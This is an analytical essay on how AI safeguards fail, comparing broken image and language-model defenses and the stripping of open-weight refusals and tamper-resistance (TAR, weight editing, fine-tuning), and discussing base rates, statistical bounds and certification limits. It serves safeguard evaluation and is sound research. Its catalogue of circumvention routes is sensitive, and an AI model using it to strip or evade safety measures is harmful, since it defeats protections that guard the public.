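Before a release, developers can test a safeguard only against attacks that already exist, but people who download the weights can also use attacks developed later. The nine cases give some idea of how much this matters.

### The nine cases side by side

In the table, the holder is whoever has the defended picture, program or model.

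| Case | Who can move last | Can the defender change it? | Does the holder want the change? | How long it stood | What broke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes, LowKey and Glaze | The trainer or forger | For new pictures only | No | About six months (Fawkes), about a year (Glaze) | Commercial recognition services; ready-made image cleaning |
| Image-classifier defenses | The attacker, in the retests | Yes | Yes | Up to about two years; adversarial training still holds | Attacks adapted to each defense |
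| Twelve language-model defenses | Either side on a hosted model; the attacker on released weights | Yes, if it isn't in released weights | Yes for prompt injection, no for jailbreaks | A few months to under two years | Automated search, trained attacker models, people |
| TAR and similar training | The attacker | No | Honest users may; attackers don't | About four months (TAR) | The developers' own attacks, rerun with small changes |
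| Refusals in Llama and Gemma | The attacker | No | People who strip them don't | 90 minutes (Gemma 4, by the attacker's own account) | Editing the weights |
| Claude Fable 5 | The provider | Yes, for every user | Yes, since the provider is the holder | Three days | A narrow jailbreak, since patched |
| SHA-1 | The people who use it | Yes, over decades | Mostly | 10 years to a theoretical attack, 22 to a collision | Better mathematics, then cheaper computing |
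| gpt-oss and Deep Ignorance | The attacker | No | Attackers don't | 14 months until a retest challenged Deep Ignorance | Unsettled |
| WizardLM-2's recall | Anyone with a copy | No | No | A few hours | People reposted the file |

The defender recovered most clearly with Fable 5 and SHA-1. Glaze's developers published a better defense, but that wasn't enough by itself because forgers kept the pictures they already had. SHA-1 took decades to replace, but the replacement mostly worked because most of the people running it wanted to be safe. Whether the people holding the old version want the new one seems to matter more than how quickly the defender can produce it.

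How long a defense lasted before it was broken is poor evidence of its strength, because that also depends on when somebody competent tried to break it. An obscure defense can survive for years because nobody cares enough to attack it.

Breaking SHA-1 required mathematics that nobody had published when it became a standard. Most of the machine-learning defenses were broken with methods that people could have tried on release day, although the 2018 retest of image defenses did need new techniques. Much of this record therefore concerns existing attacks that developers didn't run or ran badly, and it contains less evidence than one might expect about attacks that nobody had thought of.

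### Forty-two of forty-four

Four of the retests report how many of their chosen defenses failed.

| Retest | How the team chose the defenses | What counted as failure | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors, 2017 | Ten detectors from seven recent papers | The attacker evades the detector | 10 of 10 |
| ICLR 2018 | Nearly every accepted paper that claimed to withstand full access | Six complete breaks and one partial | 7 of 9 |
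| Image defenses, 2020 | For variety, from three leading conferences | Accuracy well below the claim | 13 of 13 |
| Language-model defenses, 2025 | For variety of technique | A full or substantial bypass | 12 of 12 |
| Total | | | 42 of 44 (95%) |

This is the base rate, the share of comparable past defenses that later broke. If the 44 defenses had been drawn independently and at random from all published defenses, the true rate would probably lie between about 85% and 99%. They weren't drawn that way, and the figure needs several corrections.

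Retesters choose which defenses to attack, and someone who wants to show that evaluations are poor has little reason to spend a month on a defense that looks sound. If they do try and fail to break it, the result may never be published. Tramèr and colleagues reported every defense they had chosen at the start, which rules out selective reporting, the worst form of this bias, but they had still chosen the defenses by hand.

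Athalye and colleagues had the least freedom to choose which defenses to test, and seven of the nine they tested, or 78%, failed. They left out two defenses with proofs and one that claimed to resist only attackers without full access. If all three were sound, the failure rate would be seven of twelve, or 58%. With only nine papers, the result is also compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 40% to 97%.

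Some of the 44 broken defenses lost all of their claimed robustness, while others kept part of it. Tramèr and colleagues say that they weren't trying to drive accuracy to zero, and that some of the ideas behind these defenses may well have merit. In the 2025 retest, the least successful attacks in the main results still worked 71% and 76% of the time. How much a partial failure matters depends on what the defense is for. If one success is enough for serious harm and the attacker can keep trying, a defense that fails 71% of the time is hardly better than one that always fails. For a filter meant to reduce nuisance, stopping the other 29% may be worthwhile.

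The 44 results aren't independent either. Carlini and Wagner took their ten detectors from only seven papers, seven of the nine ICLR defenses masked the gradient, and Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all four retests. He is unusually skilled at breaking defenses, so the total partly measures what an attacker like him can do. That is reasonable for testing a claim that nobody can break the defense, but it is a bad estimate of what an ordinary attacker would manage.

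Results are milder in less selective counts. In Croce and Hein's AutoAttack tests, about half of the classifiers that made no random choices lost less than five points. Among the post-quantum submissions that Bernstein counted, 48% had failed after six years. This evidence does not justify assuming a 95% failure rate for the next published defense, but even the lowest of these figures for outright failure is close to half.

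Nearly all 44 defenses had already passed their own developers' tests, so the base rate applies to defenses that have passed the usual tests, like those of a developer about to publish weights. It is much less informative about a defense that has survived a rigorous test. The few image classifiers that held up reasonably well in the 2020 retests have mostly kept their measured strength since.

### Are these the right defenses to compare?

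None of the 44 defenses was tested against an attacker who could change the weights. The attackers altered only pictures or text, even against the three language-model defenses that are stored in the weights. Someone who has a copy of the model can do the same and also retrain it. In this respect, the figure of 42 out of 44 would overstate how well safeguards in released weights hold up.

Claims about safeguards in weights can be more modest, though. Researchers claimed that most of the image defenses would withstand every small change to a picture, but they may claim only that a safeguard in weights survives some amount of retraining. The failure rate of a set of claims depends on how ambitious they are, and the claim for one of the two ICLR defenses that survived was very modest.

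Other safeguards against retraining are the closest comparison, and their record is shorter but no better. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained models protected by nine earlier methods, including TAR and RepNoise, and measured how soon their knowledge of hazardous biology came back. At one ordinary setting, the models recovered to at least 61% accuracy on the WMDP test under all nine methods, after an average of 23 to 70 training steps. At a gentler setting, the model protected by TAR was still at 31% after 510 steps, so testing only at that setting would have made TAR look successful.

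Zloczower and colleagues found one exception among their six defenses, but it held on only one model and only through the end of a limited attack. The pattern also extends beyond images and prompts. Nasr and colleagues list other branches of machine-learning security in which published defenses have kept failing, including unlearning, backdoor detection and training-data privacy.

The comparison applies less well to filtering the training data, because the 44 defenses left the wrong answer or the harmful ability in place and tried to make it hard to reach.

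### What sixty failed attacks show

A base rate describes a class of defenses. A developer also has test results for one particular model and wants to know how much confidence about future attacks those results justify.

Suppose a tester makes n attempts, each with the same chance p of success, independently of the others, and all of them fail. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce it 5% of the time satisfies

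(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 60 failed attempts, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the next one has at most about a 5% chance of success.

A 5% chance that an attack succeeds is less reassuring than it sounds, because attackers will try more than once. If each attempt independently has that chance, 100 more attempts will include at least one success with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. More testing helps, but a lot of it is needed.

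| Failed attempts in the test | Upper bound on the chance per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 more attempts, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 99.4% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

The last column is a worst case, since the true chance may be zero. To keep that worst case at 5%, the tester needs about 60 failed attempts for every attempt attackers will make. Automated testing can sometimes reach such numbers, so more funding would be enough if the number of tests were the only difficulty.

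The main problem with predicting the next attack from the last 60 is the assumption that it will resemble them. A factory inspector who tests 60 bolts can assume this because the next bolt comes off the same machine, but an attacker looks at what failed and tries something else. In Anthropic's week-long public trial of its classifiers, all the completely successful attacks came in the last two days, so the later attempts evidently differed from the earlier ones.

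The attempts in a test may also be too similar, as most of those in the TAR evaluation were. Sixty variations on one idea are much closer to one independent attempt than to sixty. Attempts also stop being independent after the first success, because whoever succeeds can publish the method and sharply raise everyone else's chance of success.

A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let q be the probability that the next attack is of a kind the tester never tried, and r its chance of success. The overall chance is then

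(1 − q)p + qr.

Testing puts a bound on p and says nothing about q or r. If p is 5%, one attack in ten is new, and new attacks work 90% of the time, the overall chance is 13.5%. A tester who then ran a million more attempts of the old kinds, and saw them all fail, would bring it down to 9% and no further. (The figures are only illustrations, since nobody knows q.)

For open weights, the chance that a real attack falls outside the tested sample is probably not small. Casper and colleagues point out that research on tampering has dealt mainly with fine-tuning, although someone who has the weights can also edit the model, prune it or steer its internal activations. Nasr and colleagues consider it inevitable that some real attacks will fall outside the sample a tester chose.

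### A proof for a limited set of changes

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated set can succeed. It doesn't depend on a sample of known attacks, so it also covers attacks in that set that nobody has invented yet.

The best-known example for image classifiers is randomized smoothing. The defender takes an ordinary classifier f, adds random noise to the picture many times, and returns the label that f gives most often. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each pixel value. Suppose there are two possible labels, and f gives the more common one to at least a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed answer can't change for any alteration δ of the picture with

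|δ| < σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here |δ| is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. A change of size 1.0 could turn a single pixel from black to white, or shift 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps out of 255 each.

The proof looks for the classifier that would be worst for the defender. Among all classifiers that give the common label to a share p of the noisy copies, the one that an alteration δ hurts most turns out to have a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Even for that one, the share after the alteration is

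Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ).

At |δ| = 1.0 in the example, this is Φ(0.33), or about 63%, so the vote is still correct. It falls to 50% at |δ| = 1.16. The argument doesn't depend on how f works inside, so it applies to networks of any size. The limit can't be raised without more information, because for any larger alteration there is some classifier with the same p whose answer would change.

The defender still has to estimate p from a sample. If 300 noisy copies all get the same label, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that p is at least 99%. The rule is valid here because the defender draws all the noise from the same distribution, which the attacker can't influence.

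The guarantee reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 was certifiably right on 49% of pictures and labeled 67% correctly without an attack. For a radius of 3.0, the figures were 12% and 44%. Cohen and colleagues thought in 2019 that no other certified defense had been shown to work on such pictures.

Guarantees are harder to give for text, because nobody has a good equivalent of "a small change" for everything a person might write. *SmoothLLM*, a defense that checks several randomly altered copies of a prompt, has a limited one. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) calls an attack string (k, ε)-unstable if it succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k of its characters have changed. For such strings, one can calculate how often the defense works. But the guarantee doesn't cover strings that survive the changes,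 and the threat model excludes attackers who adapt while the defense is running. The guarantee is still useful, but it applies only to attacks that behave like the ones people have seen.

### Why no certificate can cover every change to the weights

*Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to a model's weights to protect watermarks, hidden marks that let an owner prove where a model came from. The watermark provably survives as long as nobody moves the weights by more than a certain distance, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can move them as far as they like.

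No certificate can truthfully guarantee that a released model stays safe under every possible change to its weights. Let θ be the released weights, and let θ* be the weights of the nearest harmful and capable model of the same size and design. Adding θ* − θ to the released weights produces that model, so the certified radius must be smaller than |θ* − θ|.

By itself, this argument is rather weak. Someone who overwrites all the weights with those of a harmful model gains nothing from the release, because they already had that model, so a developer doesn't need to rule this out. The developer would like to prove that nobody can get a harmful model out of the released weights for much less than it would cost to get one without them. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues therefore exclude attackers who could afford to train a model from scratch.

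The nearest θ* is usually close. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues note that a pretrained model already lies near the weights it needs for many new tasks, and that attempts to increase this distance haven't worked. Jain and colleagues wrote in a 2023 paper, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. Any radius within which a safeguard holds is therefore probably too small to be useful.

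Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tried to certify the attacker's effort instead of the distance. Fine-tuning reduces the loss in steps, which must be smaller where the loss surface curves more sharply. For the fastest standard method of this type, the number of steps needed grows roughly with √L, where L measures the sharpest curvature. Making L 100 times larger therefore requires about ten times as many steps. Their method, SpecDef, raises the curvature without changing the model's answers, and they proved that it slows ordinary training.

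They also proved that the defense doesn't hold against an attacker who knows about it. For a broad class of defenses that includes theirs, such an attacker can restore fast training by making the model larger, and the resources this takes grow only in proportion to the model's size. They suggest using such defenses to prevent accidental misuse, and say that protection against determined attackers will require a method that doesn't rely on slowing training.

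Removing knowledge from a model doesn't guarantee that attackers can't recover it, as Rosati, Carbo and colleagues showed in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026). Their simplest example is a model with one weight, a. The input x is either −1 or 1, the right answer is x, and the model outputs ax. With a = 0, the output is always zero and carries no information about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², whose slope at a = 0 is −1, so a single training step of size 1 gives a = 1 and a perfect model.

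No real model is that simple, so they also retested the *Deep Ignorance* models. They rewrote the weights without changing any answers, apart from rounding, and then trained the models on the WMDP biology questions for 293 steps.

| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, after the rewrite | 69.3% | 54.0% |

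A different rewrite of the weights made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, although nothing had been removed from its training data. The number of steps to recovery is evidently an unreliable measure of how much knowledge is missing. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported for the filtered models is an artifact of how the weights were written down.

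I don't think the table shows that much. The filtered model was still six points behind on questions it hadn't trained on, there were only three runs of each kind, and training for 293 steps on test questions is a different attack from training for 10,000 steps on scientific papers. The paper acknowledges that filtering may still be useful. It seems right on the narrower point that a guarantee has to limit what the attacker can do in training, because facts about the released model alone aren't enough.

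### Borrowed hardness, open trials and stated margins

Cryptographers often prove a reduction, which shows that anyone who breaks a system could also solve a problem that people have studied for decades without success. As Nasr and colleagues note, such proofs cover every attacker within a limit on computing power, whatever method the attacker uses. Cryptographers rarely prove outright that a system is secure, so their confidence in it depends on their confidence that the older problem is hard.

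Nobody has a reduction of this kind for a refusal trained into weights. Encrypting the weights comes closest. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes early proposals in which a model runs, or accepts changes, only after an authorized decryption step, with the keys managed on the graphics processor. An attacker would then have to break the cipher or extract the key from the chip. No one has demonstrated this for a leading model, and it would make the weights less open, since people could no longer use and change them freely.

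Open trials with rewards produce attempts that resemble future attacks more closely than a fixed list of attacks does, because participants adapt, bring their own methods and have a reason to try hard. Nasr and colleagues want participants to have full details of the defense, and developers to publish defenses in a form that outsiders can easily attack. Even so, an unclaimed prize may mean that the defense is strong, that the prize was too small, or that somebody found a successful attack and kept it secret.

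A stated margin makes a claim easier to check. Zloczower and colleagues cite the 2019 guide to testing image defenses, which recommends doubling the attacker's effort and checking that success doesn't rise. If an attack works 4% of the time after both 500 and 1,000 training steps, a tester has some reason to expect little change at 2,000. If the rate instead rises to 12% at 1,000 steps, the first figure depended on when the tester stopped. The check doesn't show whether the safeguard would resist a different kind of attack, but it is easy to run and catches a common mistake.

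### The reply from induction

A defender of ordinary testing can argue that all security rests on induction. Nobody has proved that AES is unbreakable, and a proof by reduction only shows that a system is secure if some other problem is hard, which is assumed because nobody has solved it so far. Banks rely on AES because many capable people have tried for a long time to break it and failed. If failed attacks can justify confidence in AES, it seems unfair to dismiss them as evidence for a language model's safeguards.

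Failed attacks are evidence that a defense is sound, but how strong that evidence is depends on how often unsound defenses also pass. Suppose that of nine defenses like those of ICLR 2018, which had all passed their developers' tests, two are sound and seven are not. If all nine are tested again, the two sound ones will pass, along with any unsound ones that the new tests fail to break.

| Test | Unsound defenses that pass | Share of passing defenses that are sound |
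|---|---|---|
| More known attacks | 80% | 2 / (2 + 5.6), or 26% |
| A demanding adaptive test | 10% | 2 / (2 + 0.7), or 74% |

The pass rates are made up, but the comparison doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Passing another round of familiar attacks barely raises confidence above the initial 22%, while passing a test that most bad defenses would fail raises it much more. AES has been through many of these harder tests. Adversarial training has been through several, so confidence in its modest figures is also reasonable. A clean record against a public list of attacks doesn't yet justify similar confidence in a new safeguard.

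A developer about to publish weights also needs stronger evidence than a cryptographer does, because people can replace a cipher that fails.

A safeguard that delays or deters many users does some good even if it eventually fails. Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tested but still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. A delay is most useful when somebody uses the time, and it gets shorter once anyone shares an altered copy of the model. A developer who defends a safeguard on the grounds that it delays attackers should be able to say roughly how long the delay will last and what the time is for.

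### Claims that known-attack tests can support

A test is most conclusive when the defense fails. One successful attack within the threat model refutes a claim of robustness, whatever happens later, so running known attacks is an easy way to reject bad defenses before release.

Passing a test supports a claim about the attacks already tried, provided the claim is worded to match the test. Tamirisa and colleagues worded theirs this way when they called TAR the first method "robust under the rigorous red-teaming evaluation that we consider". Readers who remembered only "robust" took away a stronger claim. Tests also support comparisons between versions. If the same attacks, with the same budget and judge, succeed 40% of the time against one version and 10% against the next, the developer has made those attacks less effective. The developer can also rerun the tests on each new release to check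 that old weaknesses haven't returned.

If a tester removes a safeguard for $200, the cheapest attack costs at most $200. Developers usually want to claim a minimum cost, but successful attacks can't establish one, and failed attacks show only that those methods didn't work within the tester's budget.

Tests can support forecasts when nobody is adapting to defeat the safeguard. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own invoices isn't trying to bypass the safeguard, and next year's customers will probably do much the same as this year's. If a developer runs 300 ordinary fine-tuning jobs, chosen to match what customers do, and the safeguard survives them all, the rule of three puts the failure rate for similar jobs at no more than about 1%.
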